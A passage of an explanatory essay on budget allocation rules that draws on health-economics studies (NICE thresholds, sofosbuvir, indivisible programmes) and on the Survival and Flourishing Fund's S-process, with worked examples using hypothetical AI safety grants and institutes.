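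*Which health technologies should be funded?*, which proposes a way of setting priorities for Israel's health system, says that the conditions for ranking by cost per QALY seldom hold and that a ratio doesn't show whether a treatment is affordable. A treatment can be very cheap per QALY and still use up the budget because so many people need it. Birch and Gafni also remained critical, arguing in a later response to a proposed reconciliation that it wrongly treated comparisons between two treatments as measures of the effect of slightly expanding one of them.

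### Treating patients alike

A health service can shrink a drug programme by treating fewer people. Sendi and Al (2003), in *Revisiting the decision rule of cost-effectiveness analysis under certainty and uncertainty*, recommend integer programming because nobody can treat half a patient, but rounding to a whole person makes almost no difference in a programme for thousands of patients. Fairness is a stronger reason to treat such programmes as indivisible.

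Sendi reports a 1996 survey in which Peter Ubel and colleagues asked people to choose between two screening tests for colon cancer with a budget of $200,000. One test cost $200,000 for the whole population and would prevent 1,000 deaths. The other cost $400,000 for the whole population and would prevent 2,200 deaths, but the budget covered only half the population, so it would prevent 1,100. Among prospective jurors, 56% chose the less effective test for everyone, as did 53% of medical ethicists and 41% of experts in medical decision making. The people who chose it were willing to accept 100 more deaths so that everyone would have the same test.

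Epstein and colleagues measured how much is lost by requiring this kind of equality, using treatments that NICE had appraised in 2002 and 2003. They were exploring a proposal by the economist Alan Maynard and his colleagues to give NICE a yearly budget from which it would have to pay for everything it recommended. NICE would then have to compare all its options with one another instead of judging each alone.

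| Programme | Patients at the start | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 4.8 million adults, 1.1 million older people, 25,000 older people in residential care, 4.0 million children | No drug, amantadine, oseltamivir or zanamivir |
| Non-Hodgkin's lymphoma | 1,243 people under 60, 236 over 60 | Standard chemotherapy, with or without rituximab |
| Diabetes | 117,000 people with type 1, 39,000 with type 2 | Standard insulin or the long-acting insulin glargine |

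The study counted costs and QALYs over 15 years and included people who would fall ill in the first five years. Each of the eight patient groups could receive a mixture of treatments. Epstein and colleagues found the best allocation for total budgets of £20M, £50M, £180M and £240M. As the budget grew, the treatments in the best allocation changed, and so did the group that received a mixture.

They then added limits on when the health service could spend the money, which a single cost-effectiveness threshold can't handle. One version let the service spend at most a fifteenth of the total each year. The other required it to spend everything in the first five years and to match any later cost with savings elsewhere in the same year. With a total of £180M, both versions left some of the money unspent and produced less health than the flexible budget. The five-year rule caused no loss when the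 total was below £75M. *The Return of the Five Year Plan* (Epstein, Chalabi and colleagues, 2004), an earlier version of the work, also found that letting the health service move money between years would improve the population's health.

Next, Epstein and colleagues required everyone in a group to receive the same treatment. They started from the plan with equal yearly limits because, under a single limit, at most one group receives a mixture of treatments, and making several groups indivisible would have caused no additional loss.

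- **Type 1 diabetes.** The requirement cost 520 QALYs. Some of these patients had been due to receive the more effective insulin, and now none did. The money this released paid for better treatment in other groups, but the gains there didn't make up for the loss.
- **Lymphoma in people under 60.** The requirement cost 19 QALYs.
- **All eight groups at once.** This cost no more than the requirement for type 1 diabetes alone, because once those patients all received the same insulin, the other groups no longer needed mixtures.

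They also tested a broader idea of fairness, in which patients with the same disease have the same chance of getting the better treatment, whatever their age or type of diabetes. Requiring this for either disease also reduced health, by a different amount for each, and requiring it for both reduced health more.

The published version of *Efficiency, equity, and budgetary policies* (Epstein, Chalabi and colleagues, 2007) describes the indivisibility of a patient group as essentially a concern for equal treatment. A health service could, in principle, give up the equal-treatment rule and recover the 520 QALYs. An AI safety funder can likewise give up a promise to a grantee, but it can't make three quarters of an institute work if the institute needs all its staff.

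Epstein and colleagues also answered Johannesson and Weinstein's argument that budgets are too vague for this kind of calculation. They wrote that Britain's health service has fixed annual budgets, and that NICE was causing confusion and delay by recommending treatments without saying what should be cut to make room for them. They think the method is feasible wherever there is a fixed budget and a limited number of clear options. A funder's annual grant round can meet both conditions, although its estimates of benefit will be much less certain than those for insulin.

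## Projects that can be funded at several sizes

A funder who can't fund part of an institute may still be able to fund a smaller one. Applicants often have different plans for different budgets, such as a small team, a full research group or a large centre, and the funder can choose at most one. Economists call such options mutually exclusive. Ranking them by benefit-cost ratio usually favours the smallest, because the first dollars tend to do the most good.

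Suppose a second alignment institute, separate from the $160M one on the original list, could open at any of three sizes.

| Version | Cost ($M) | Benefit (points) | Ratio | Net benefit at a bar of 0.4 | Extra cost ($M) | Extra benefit (points) | Incremental ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 16 | 0.8 | 8 | 20 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Medium | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 16 | 40 | 24 | 0.6 |
| Large | 160 | 76 | 0.48 | 12 | 100 | 36 | 0.36 |

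The last three columns compare each version with the next smaller one, and the small version with no institute. Moving from small to medium costs another $40M and adds 24 points, so the incremental ratio is 24 ÷ 40 = 0.6. Spending the same $40M on open-ended grants would add only 16 points. Moving from medium to large costs another $100M and adds 36 points, while grants would add 40. The funder should therefore choose the medium version, which also has the largest net benefit. A funder who ranks the versions by ratio picks the small one and ends up 8 points worse off.

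Comparing each version's own ratio with the bar causes the opposite mistake. The large version yields 0.48 points per $1M, above the bar of 0.4, so it beats spending all $160M on grants. But the excellent return on the first $20M raises that average and hides the poor return on the last $100M.

A version's net benefit is the sum of the net benefits of the steps that lead to it. The three steps are worth 20 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 8, 40 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 8 and 100 × (0.36 − 0.4) = −4 points, so the small, medium and large versions have net benefits of 8, 16 and 12 points. The incremental ratios also determine the best choice at any bar. The funder should build nothing if the bar is above 0.8, the small version if it is between 0.6 and 0.8, the medium one if it is between 0.36 and 0.6, and the large one if it is below 0.36.

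The ratio rule works for separate projects because funding the fellowship doesn't stop the funder from funding the evaluations group next, whereas funding the small institute rules out the medium one. The funder can still use the rule by treating each upgrade as a separate project and ranking everything by incremental ratio: the fellowship (1.0), the evaluations group and the small institute (0.8 each), the policy group (0.7), the upgrade to medium (0.6), grants (0.4) and the upgrade to large (0.36). A budget of $100M runs out after the policy group, and $140M also covers the upgrade to medium. This works only if the incremental ratios fall as the versions grow. Otherwise, an upgrade would rank ahead of the version it upgrades.

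### Dominance and extended dominance

Health economists face the same problem when a patient can have only one of several treatments. Before they calculate incremental ratios, they discard options that can't be the best choice.

One option *dominates* another if it costs no more, does at least as much good, and is better on at least one of the two. Suppose the second institute also had a $70M version in an expensive city, worth 38 points. The medium version dominates it, because it costs $10M less and yields 2 points more.

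*Extended dominance* rules out an option when a mixture of a cheaper one and a more expensive one would do more good for the same money. Suppose there is a $100M version worth 50 points, and no other version is both cheaper and better. A mixture of 60% medium ($60M, 40 points) and 40% large ($160M, 76 points) would also cost 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 160 = $100M, but would yield 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 76 = 54.4 points. Analysts can spot such an option because the incremental ratio rises after it. Moving from medium to the $100M version returns 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 points per extra $1M, and moving from there to large returns 26 ÷ 60 = 0.43.

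A funder who leaves either of these versions on the list may overspend. The ratio of 0.43 is above the bar of 0.4, so the last step seems to justify the large institute. The $70M version has the same effect, since going from it to the large institute returns 38 ÷ 90 = 0.42. Once the funder removes both and compares the large institute with the medium version, the ratio is 0.36, which is below the bar. An applicant who wanted the largest grant could exploit this by offering a poor option in the middle.

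A health service can split its patients between two treatments, but one institute can't be 60% medium and 40% large. Extended dominance is still a safe filter for a funder whose spare money earns a steady return elsewhere, because the $100M version never has the largest net benefit. It beats the medium version only if the bar is below 0.25, and the large version only if the bar is above 0.43. The $100M version could be the right choice for a funder with exactly $100M and nothing else worth buying, who can't afford the large version and would get 50 points instead of the medium version's 40.

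### Versions and separate projects together

Pannell Discussions' *Ranking projects based on cost-effectiveness* also warns against ranking versions of a project by their ratios, because this favours small versions. As a project grows, its marginal costs normally rise and its marginal benefits normally fall. If the benefits are measured in money, the post recommends the version with the highest net present value that the budget allows. If they are not, Pannell sees no way to subtract the costs from them and suggests the affordable version with the largest benefit. Pannell calls this "a fudge" because it assumes that the leftover money can't be spent on anything else.

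A funding bar makes the fudge unnecessary because it converts costs into points. With a $200M budget, the fudge selects the large institute, which leaves $40M for grants, for a total of 76 + 16 = 92 points. The medium institute and $140M of grants yield 40 + 56 = 96 points. Net present value also selects the large institute if the analyst values each point at $10M instead of using the bar ($760M − $160M = $600M, against $400M − $60M = $340M for the medium institute).

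When a list mixes separate projects with several versions of one project, Pannell recommends integer programming. Each version *j* of project *i* gets its own yes-or-no variable xᵢⱼ, and the extra condition

Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every project *i*

stops the funder from buying two versions of the same thing. Dynamic programming needs only a small change. At each budget, the funder compares leaving the institute out with including it at each size. The table shows the best total for each choice, in points, when the fellowship, the evaluations group, the policy group and the grants are also available.

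| Second institute | Budget of $100M | Budget of $200M |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 111 |
| Small | 79 | 119 |
| Medium | 72 | 127 |
| Large | Too expensive | 108 |

With $100M, the small institute is best, because the medium one leaves enough money for the evaluations group but not for the fellowship and the policy group as well. With $200M, funding the medium institute displaces only grants.

### Fixed costs and increasing returns

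So far, each extra dollar has achieved less than the one before. For new organisations, the opposite is often true at first, because they have to pay for premises, managers and computing equipment before they can produce much research. Suppose the institute on the original list could open at $20M or $60M as well as $160M, with benefits of 2, 30 and 104 points.

| Cost ($M) | Benefit (points) | Ratio | Incremental ratio | Net benefit at a bar of 0.4 |
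|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −6 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 6 |
| 160 | 104 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 40 |

The largest version is the best, although the first step looks worthless. A funder who starts with the smallest version and stops at the first step that fails the bar never builds anything. Extended dominance removes both smaller versions, because a mixture of no institute and the largest one would yield 39 points for $60M. The funder then has to choose between the largest institute and none.

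A simple formula for fixed costs is

benefit = r × (cost − F),

where F is the money the organisation must spend before it achieves anything and r is the return on every dollar after that. The ratio is then r × (1 − F ÷ cost), which rises towards r as the organisation grows. The smaller two versions fit this formula if r is 0.7 and F is about $17M. Setting the net benefit to zero gives the smallest size worth funding, r × F ÷ (r − bar), which is $40M at a bar of 0.4. Below that size the money does more good in grants, even though each dollar beyond the overhead earns 0.7.

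An institute's returns may rise at first, then fall once it has hired the best available people. The incremental ratio then crosses the bar twice, and net benefit is lowest at the first crossing and highest at the second. Before starting, the funder has to check that net benefit at the second crossing is above zero, because the next dollar can be worth spending even when the project as a whole isn't.

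Elbasha and Messonnier (2004), in *Cost‐effectiveness analysis and health care resource allocation*, argue that the returns of health care programmes often vary with scale, and distinguish returns with respect to population, effectiveness and quality. They show that rules based on incremental ratios or cost–benefit tests are optimal only when returns are constant, and derive rules for the other cases.

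A programme's measured ratio at one size can be misleading at another. The institute's ratio of 0.65 holds only at $160M, and someone who applied it at $20M would expect 13 points instead of 2. Comparing net benefits gives the right answer in the table because it uses a separate estimate for each size. AI safety funders seldom have those estimates, since an organisation's record covers only the budgets it has had. Disappointing results from a $20M institute are weak evidence against a $160M one, and a team of five that does excellent work may not keep doing so after growing to fifty.

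### The S-process

Three sizes are a crude description of an organisation that could use almost any sum. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn makes grants, asks its evaluators to draw a curve instead. It calls the method the S-process, short for "simulation process". The round in the second half of 2021 distributed $9.6M, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. It went as follows:

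1. Tallinn drew up a list of suitable evaluators, called recommenders, and chose six of them, partly at random.
2. For every applicant, each recommender entered the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the curvature of the line between those two points.
3. The recommenders also valued an imaginary applicant called "hold", which represented keeping the money for a later round.
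4. They investigated applicants, debated them in meetings that lasted hours, and revised their numbers until a deadline.
5. The funders decided how much money each recommender would direct. The largest share was about twice the smallest.
6. Software simulated the recommenders taking turns. At each turn, one of them gave $1,000 to the applicant whose next dollar was worth the most on that recommender's curves.

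Suppose a recommender is considering two applicants, Ash and Birch. The first dollar to Ash is worth 1.0 points per $1M, and the value of each further dollar falls linearly to zero at $400,000. Birch's value starts at 0.8 and falls linearly to zero at $800,000. The recommender gives Ash the first $80,000, which lowers the value of Ash's next dollar to 0.8, the same as Birch's. It then funds both, splitting the money so that their values stay equal. A $500,000 budget runs out when both values reach 0.5, with $200,000 for Ash and $300,000 for Birch.

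If the recommender has $1M and values "hold" at a constant 0.4, Ash gets $240,000 and Birch gets $400,000, because the next dollar to either would be worth less than 0.4. The other $360,000 stays with the funders. The value of "hold" is therefore a funding bar, which each recommender sets separately.

This procedure applies the ratio rule to thousands of small steps. For a single recommender whose curves all fall, it gives the best allocation to within $1,000, by the same exchange argument that supports the ratio rule. It never has to fund a later step before an earlier one, because the earlier one is always worth at least as much.

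The guarantee doesn't extend to the group. One recommender's 0.8 may mean something different from another's, so the software compares values only within each person's list. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in 2021 and 2024, concludes in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) that an applicant mostly needs a "champion" who values it highly. An organisation that everyone ranks tenth can end up with nothing. The 2021 software also treated "useless" and "harmful" alike, so one recommender could fund an organisation that the others considered harmful.

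The procedure also can't handle lumpy projects, such as an institute whose first $20M achieves little and whose next $140M achieves a great deal. The 2021 curves could only fall, so nobody could enter such a project. Allowing curves to rise wouldn't have helped, because the software considers only the next $1,000. It would compare the institute's 0.1 with the 0.4 available elsewhere and never reach the more productive $140M.

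A recommender could instead enter a flat value of 0.65, the institute's average at full size, up to $160M. The software would then start funding the institute, but it might run out of money at $60M, where the institute yields 30 points instead of the 39 that the flat value implies. The same problem can arise with small grants, since a new organisation that needs $300,000 to hire its first staff can't open with $120,000.

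### Asking for more

Under the 2021 curves, applicants could get larger grants by asking for more money. By default, the value of each dollar fell in a straight line from the first dollar to the last useful one, and recommenders tended to base the end of the line on what the applicant said it could spend. If Ash persuades the recommender that it can use $800,000 instead of $400,000, the end of its line moves, and its grant at a bar of 0.4 doubles from $240,000 to $480,000, even though the first $240,000 of work is the same.

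Recommenders could partly correct for this by distorting the curve so that value stayed high up to the amount they wanted to give and then fell sharply. But that meant choosing the grant first and fitting the curve to it, which defeated the purpose of asking for a curve.

Zvi had described this incentive after the 2021 round, and in 2024 many applicants asked for far more than they had ever spent. Zvi reviewed the list again to reward modest requests and look harder at organisations that planned to grow unusually fast. By then the software let recommenders build a curve out of several straight pieces. They could give the first $100,000 a very high value and anything beyond it almost none, so a request for $500,000 no longer made the first $100,000 easier to get. Zvi guesses that a larger request still helps a little on average, though it backfired with at least one recommender.

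### The procedure in 2025 and 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has kept its core method but added several steps. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve recommenders, six on a main track, three on a fairness track and three on a freedom track. Tallinn drew curves showing how much he valued giving each recommender more money to direct. He could also adjust the final grants, which gives him a way to correct for projects that need funding in lumps.

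The round also included a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose curves average everyone else's. It helps organisations that many people like moderately. Of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a research organisation, $676,000 came from this simulated participant. It accounted for $3.58M of the $34.33M recommended in the round, so champions still directed most of the money.

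Applicants could take part of their funding as a matching pledge, which pays out only if other donors also give. The software raised these applicants' scores to reflect the outside money. As with any shared cost, whether that is right depends on what the outside donors would otherwise have funded.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) lists 89 organisations that received grants, averaging about $386,000 each. The published amounts run from $15,950 to just over $2 million. Small grants like these suit established organisations with several donors better than new ones that need a minimum sum to begin.

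Because the curves cover amounts that nobody has yet given, the fund can also calculate how it would divide a larger budget. For *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund reran the simulation with an extra $5M and with an extra $15M. Manifold for Charity would have received $580,000 of the extra $5M and $780,000 of the extra $15M. METR, which evaluates AI models, would have received $220,000 and $1.21M. A single ratio for each organisation couldn't have shown that Manifold for Charity was the better use of the smaller increase and METR of the larger one.

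For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20M to $40M. It kept the three tracks and added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. To be sure of consideration, an applicant first had to win a "speculation grant", a quick award from one of a group of people the fund trusts to make early decisions. The fund also used these grants in 2024, when the main round paid an organisation only the difference between the amount recommended for it and what it had already received.

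The curves depend on the recommenders' judgements. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by a 2026 recommender named Zach, describes an experienced colleague whose curves showed no value in extra money beyond $1.7M for any applicant, which amounts to a limit on the size of any grant. The colleague changed some of the curves after Zach objected, although a commenter who may have been that colleague said the numbers made more sense in context. Zach also thinks that recommenders paid too little attention to how long applicants' existing money would last, and that many didn't understand the settings for matching pledges.

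Recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on the round. The organisers told Zach that recommenders had to skim about 200 applications but form opinions on only 50. A recommender who spent all 30 hours on those 50 would have had 36 minutes for each, which is very little time to estimate how an organisation's value changes with its budget. Zach and Zvi both say they spent more than 30 hours.

Zvi's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a new platform that uses the S-process for any donor giving at least $100,000 a year, with about $20M expected in its first round. Its evaluators can ignore applications outside the fields they know, so they have more time for each curve they draw.

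## Projects large enough to change the bar

Subtracting the funding bar times the cost from a project's benefit is correct for projects of any size only if the fallback's return per dollar stays constant, as it does with the open-ended grants. Few real funders have a fallback like that. A funder that needs $160M for the alignment institute would cut its own weakest programmes first, then better ones, and lose more benefit per dollar with each cut.

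Suppose the institute's money comes from three groups of existing programmes.

| Money taken | Return (points per $1M) | Benefit lost | Total lost so far | Average loss per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $60M | 0.4 | 24 | 24 | 0.4 |
| Next $60M | 0.6 | 36 | 60 | 0.5 |
| Last $40M | 0.8 | 32 | 92 | 0.575 |

The institute yields 104 points and displaces 92, so its net benefit is 12 points. A funder who multiplied the bar by the institute's cost would have estimated the displaced benefit at only 64 points and the net benefit at 40. If the institute yielded 90 points, the same funder would estimate a net benefit of 26 points when the true figure was −2.

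### The right charge

Let V(B) be the most benefit that a funder can get from a budget of B without the new project. If the project costs c and yields b, the funder's total changes from V(B) to b + V(B − c), so the net benefit is

b − [V(B) − V(B − c)].

The part in square brackets is everything that the project displaces. The shadow price λ is the slope of V, so the same charge is the sum of the shadow prices of all the dollars between B − c and B:

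V(B) − V(B − c) = ∫ λ(s) ds, from s = B − c to s = B.

When programmes are divisible, the shadow price rises or stays the same as the budget shrinks. Every dollar in that range is therefore worth at least as much as the last one, so the charge is at least λ(B) × c. It equals λ(B) × c if the shadow price is constant over the range, as it is with the open-ended grants. The first formula also holds for indivisible programmes, but a larger project may then face a lower charge per dollar, as the $30M project did in the earlier example.

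The benefit subtracted for displaced work also depends on which programmes the funder cuts. A $40M project displaces 16 points of benefit if the money comes from the weakest programmes, which yield 0.4 points per $1M, but 32 points if it comes from programmes that yield 0.8.

The funder should use the average loss of 0.575 points per $1M if it must fund all or none of the institute, and the loss from the last dollar if it can choose the institute's size. *Pricing implications of non-marginal budgetary impacts in health technology assessment* (Howdon and Lomas, 2017) shows that a health service should expand a divisible treatment only until the care it displaces is equally good. If the institute yielded 0.65 points per $1M at every size, the funder should stop at $120M, where the institute yields 78 points and displaces 60. The net benefit is 18 points, compared with 12 for the full institute,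 because the last $40M would yield 26 points and displace 32.

A health service that buys a drug for only some patients refuses others with the same need. Howdon and Lomas reply that the threat of partial purchase may be enough to avoid this, because a manufacturer who expects partial sales has a reason to cut the price until the health service can treat everyone.

### Sofosbuvir

Hepatitis C is a virus that damages the liver. About 160,000 people in England had a chronic infection in 2012, and more than half of them didn't know. Sofosbuvir, a pill from the drug company Gilead, made treatment shorter and more effective, at a list price of £34,983 for 12 weeks.

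NICE (2015) recommended sofosbuvir for the patient groups in which it was cost-effective at the threshold then in use, £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. For previously untreated people with the most common strain, adding sofosbuvir to the standard drugs cost £17,500 per QALY. NICE rejected it for several other groups, including one in which it cost £46,300 per QALY.

The NHS normally has three months to make a recommended treatment available. HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, obtained an internal NHS England note that put the cost of a new hepatitis C drug at £1 billion in 2015 and called it "prohibitive". The note proposed cutting the cost by more than half by giving priority to people with the worst liver disease. *Hepatitis C drug delayed by NHS due to high cost* (Boseley, January 2015) gave the price as £1 billion for every 20,000 people treated and described the delay as unprecedented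 for a NICE-approved drug.

NHS England's formal case for a delay concerned capacity. It wanted time to set up a network of specialist centres and a patient database, and it expected many people who had avoided the older drugs to come forward. Gilead answered that there was no evidence that the drug needed a new network, and patient and professional groups said clinics already had trained staff. NICE was wary of overruling the body that had to provide the care, and extended the deadline to 31 July 2015.

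Gornall, Hoey and Ozieranski (2016) investigated the dispute in *A pill too hard to swallow* for the BMJ, a medical journal. According to Fierce Pharma's *England's NHS waged a tense behind-the-scenes fight against pricey hep C drugs*, they found that NHS England had inflated its forecast of patient numbers to make the hepatitis C drugs look unaffordable, then limited treatment with quotas after NICE approved the drugs. Quotas are a form of partial funding, but these came out of a budget dispute, and NHS England did not weigh the last patient treated against the care displaced.

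### "Cost-effective but unaffordable"

Lomas, Claxton and colleagues, health economists at York, argue in *Resolving the ‘cost-effective but unaffordable’ ‘paradox’* that hepatitis C drugs couldn't be both cost-effective and unaffordable. They point out that a treatment is affordable if it does more good than whatever the health service gives up to pay for it, and that "cost-effective" should mean the same thing. If a treatment passes the threshold and still seems unaffordable, the threshold must understate what the treatment displaces.

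They estimated how much more a large treatment displaces by comparing richer and poorer parts of the NHS in 2008/09:

1. The NHS divided most of its money among 151 local authorities called primary care trusts. A formula set a target budget for each, but actual budgets moved towards the targets slowly. As a result, 84 trusts had less than their target, by 2.1% on average, and 65 had more, by 3.0%.
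2. For each disease area, they estimated how much spending rises when a trust's whole budget rises by 1%. For the nine areas with usable death rates, they also estimated how much mortality falls when spending on that area rises by 1%.
3. They made these estimates for the two groups of trusts separately, but used the separate figures only where the groups differed significantly. That happened in 5 of 31 cases.
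4. They converted the results into QALYs. An extra QALY cost £12,047 in the trusts below target and £13,464 in those above it. An earlier estimate for all trusts together was £12,936.
5. They drew a straight line through the two results, showing QALYs per pound at each level of spending. The health that a treatment displaces is the area under the line across the spending it takes away. That area is a trapezium, so it equals the cost times the average of the QALYs per pound at the two ends.

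They applied this to £772M, the estimated cost of a pill combining sofosbuvir with a second drug, as if the NHS had to pay it all in one year. The average cost per QALY for spending of that size is £12,452, so paying for the pill displaces 61,997 QALYs. Using the constant £12,936 per QALY gives 59,677, which is 2,320 too low, an error of 3.9%.

Size accounts for less than a third of even this small error. Most of it arises because the straight line doesn't pass exactly through the earlier estimate, and gives about £12,585 per QALY for the first pound. At that constant rate, the whole £772M would displace about 61,340 QALYs, so the slope of the line adds only about 650, or 1.1%. The slope rests on five significant differences, some of which may be due to chance.

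The choice of threshold made a far larger difference. At £20,000 per QALY, spending £772M displaces 38,600 QALYs. At £30,000, it displaces about 25,700, less than half of what Lomas and colleagues estimated. On their figures, a treatment at £17,500 per QALY does more harm than good no matter how few patients need it. The hepatitis C drugs were so expensive in total that the NHS noticed the problem, but the same threshold also understated the health displaced by small treatments.

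Lomas and colleagues also suggest spreading the cost of a large treatment over several years, either by government borrowing or by paying the manufacturer in instalments. They estimate that this would be worth up to £30M for the £772M pill, or 3.9% of its cost. That is slightly above the Treasury's 3.5% rate but probably below what manufacturers would charge. If only the effect of size counts, the benefit falls to about £8M, which wouldn't cover the cost of borrowing.

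Paying in instalments helps more when the displaced programmes differ as much as those in the AI safety example. If the same three groups of programmes come up for funding every year, a funder who pays for the institute over three years takes about $53M a year from the weakest group. This displaces 64 points instead of 92, and the institute's net benefit returns to 40.

### NICE's budget impact test

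NICE and NHS England responded to the dispute with a separate test of total cost, proposed by NICE in 2016 and introduced in 2017. NICE calculates what a recommended treatment will cost the NHS, and if the cost exceeds a limit in any of the first three years, NHS England negotiates with the company. The limit was initially £20M. In *New 'budget impact test' an unpopular and flawed attempt* (Medical Xpress, 2017), the bioethicist Annette Rid and colleagues object that the test delays expensive treatments regardless of their cost-effectiveness or any other value.

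The limit is now £40M. NHS England's *Budget Impact Test threshold consultation* reports that 32 of 45 respondents supported the increase, which NHS England had agreed, in a pricing deal with the industry, to consider. Drug companies and their trade bodies made up about two thirds of the respondents. Opponents mostly feared it would increase spending on medicines.

The test is badly placed as a correction for size. On Lomas and colleagues' line, a £40M treatment displaces about 3,180 QALYs, and its size accounts for only two of them. A treatment just above the limit should therefore face almost the same cost-per-QALY standard as one just below it. The test makes more sense as a bargaining tool, because a lower price reduces what any treatment displaces. Australia's drug committee came closer to correcting for size when it held the hepatitis C drugs to a stricter cost per QALY because of their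 likely effect on the budget.

### The threshold since 2025

In December 2025, the British government announced an increase in NICE's range to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY, and NICE (2026) confirmed in April that its committees were using the new range. It applies to new appraisals and those already under way, but NICE won't routinely reopen old rejections. It doesn't apply to treatments for ultra-rare diseases, which have their own range of £100,000 to £300,000. The government also consulted on giving ministers the power to set the threshold.

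The increase was part of a trade deal with the United States. According to OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, the deal also commits Britain to raising its spending on medicines from 0.3% to 0.6% of GDP. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, object that nobody justified the new range with evidence about what the NHS gives up. They cite evidence that an extra QALY costs about £13,000, so they think the threshold should have fallen.

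They also cite an estimate that spending an extra £1 billion a year on new medicines would cause about 4,500 deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs, or one QALY for roughly every £8,400. At their own figure of £13,000 per QALY, the loss would be about 77,000 QALYs, still far more than the 29,000 to 40,000 that the same money buys at the new threshold.

Supporters of the increase in NICE thresholds expect faster access to new drugs and more investment by drug companies. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports a November estimate by the industry's trade body, which includes the patients who gain but not those who lose when the money comes from other services.

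Each newly approved medicine may add little to spending, but the total increase is large. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* reports that the government has budgeted for spending on branded medicines to rise by £3.3 billion, or 25%, by 2028/29. A threshold based on the last pound of spending understates what a group of approvals displaces, just as it does for one expensive drug. Likewise, an AI safety funder who approves sixteen $10M projects at a bar of 0.4 displaces 92 points, the same as one who approves the institute.

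### New money and new capacity

A large increase in the budget, by contrast, lowers the bar. In a numerical example by McKenna and colleagues, the cost of an extra unit of health rises from about £4,700 to £14,000 as the budget grows.

Suppose a new donor gives the AI safety funder another $160M, and the best uses for it other than the institute yield 0.3 points per $1M. Funding the institute displaces 160 × 0.3 = 48 points, so its net benefit is 104 − 48 = 56. A funder who still used a bar of 0.4 would undervalue the institute, and would also reject projects yielding 0.35 and hold the new money for something better. If the donor would give the money only for the institute, funding it displaces none of the funder's other projects, and the points to subtract depend, as with any shared cost, on what the donor would otherwise have done.

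Several AI safety funders expect much larger budgets soon. If they are right, paying for a large project in later years would displace weaker programmes than paying for it now, which favours committing early and paying in instalments. If the money doesn't arrive, the funder must cut good programmes to pay the remaining instalments.

A large project can also raise the returns on later spending. The institute might train researchers or build testing tools for other organisations. If this lifts the return on the next $200M of grants from 0.4 to 0.45 points per $1M, the institute adds another 200 × 0.05 = 10 points. That would turn the 90-point institute's net loss of 2 points into a gain of 8.

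The funder should add these points to the institute's benefit and then judge later projects against the new bar of 0.45, because the money they use could now achieve more elsewhere. The old bar would overrate them. An applicant can claim almost any effect on the bar, so the funder needs to ask which later grants would improve and by how much. A rise of 0.05 points per $1M on $20M of grants adds only 1 point.

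### How large the error is

For moderate sizes there is a rough formula. If the shadow price rises by *e*% for each 1% that a project takes from the rest of the budget, the bar times the cost falls short of the true charge by about

½ × *e* × (the project's share of the budget).

Lomas and colleagues' line implies an *e* of about 2.2 for the NHS. The £772M pill took about 1% of the budget, which gives the 1.1% effect. A $160M institute would take 16% of an AI safety funder's $1 billion budget. If the funder's returns fell off as steeply as the NHS's, the institute would displace about 18% more than the bar implies, or 75 points instead of 64. Nobody has measured *e* for AI safety, and it could be much higher for a funder with a few excellent grantees and many mediocre ones.

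The correction is therefore worth making when a project, or a group of projects approved together, takes a large share of the money the funder can still move, and the programmes it displaces differ a lot in quality. It matters less if the funder can spread the payments over time, or if other donors would fund the programmes it cuts.

In the running example, the error is 28 points, and the correction changes the decision only when the funder's best estimate of the benefit lies between 64 and 92 points, a factor of 1.4. The benefit of a real institute could easily be uncertain by a factor of ten, say from 33 points to 330. The bar is also uncertain, as Sempere's floor and research benchmark differ by a factor of five.

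Honest mistakes about benefits might average out over many grants, but the error from size doesn't, because it always favours the large project. It is also easier to correct. A funder deciding on a $160M institute can list the programmes it would cut or turn down to pay for it, and estimate their benefits with the same method and assumptions. If the method exaggerates every benefit by a factor of three, it does so on both sides of the comparison, and the decision doesn't change.

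## Projects with uncertain results

An error that inflates the estimates for every project equally rarely changes a decision. Errors that differ between projects are more harmful, and they affect the ratio rule and the net-benefit rule differently. Projects can also cost more than expected or fail completely.

### Averages and ratios

A project that yields 10 points and is equally likely to cost $5M or $45M will have a ratio of either 2 or 0.22 points per $1M. The average of these ratios is 1.11, which is higher than that of every project on the original list. But the project's average cost is $25M, and 10 points divided by $25M is 0.4 points per $1M, which is no better than the open-ended grants.

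Net benefit gives only one answer. At a bar of 0.4, the project gains 10 − 2 = 8 points if it is cheap and loses 18 − 10 = 8 points if it is expensive. Its expected net benefit is zero, so the funder has no reason to prefer it to the grants.

Net benefit behaves this way because it is linear, meaning that the average of the results equals the result of the averages:

expected (b − λc) = expected b − λ × expected c.

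A risk-neutral funder values a 50% chance of 20 points as much as 10 points for certain. Such a funder needs only each project's expected benefit and expected cost, even if the ranges are wide or high costs tend to go with high benefits. Sendi points out that the bar can be uncertain too, because it depends on the last programme funded, whose costs and effects are uncertain. If the bar is independent of the project's cost, the funder can use the bar's average value in points per dollar.

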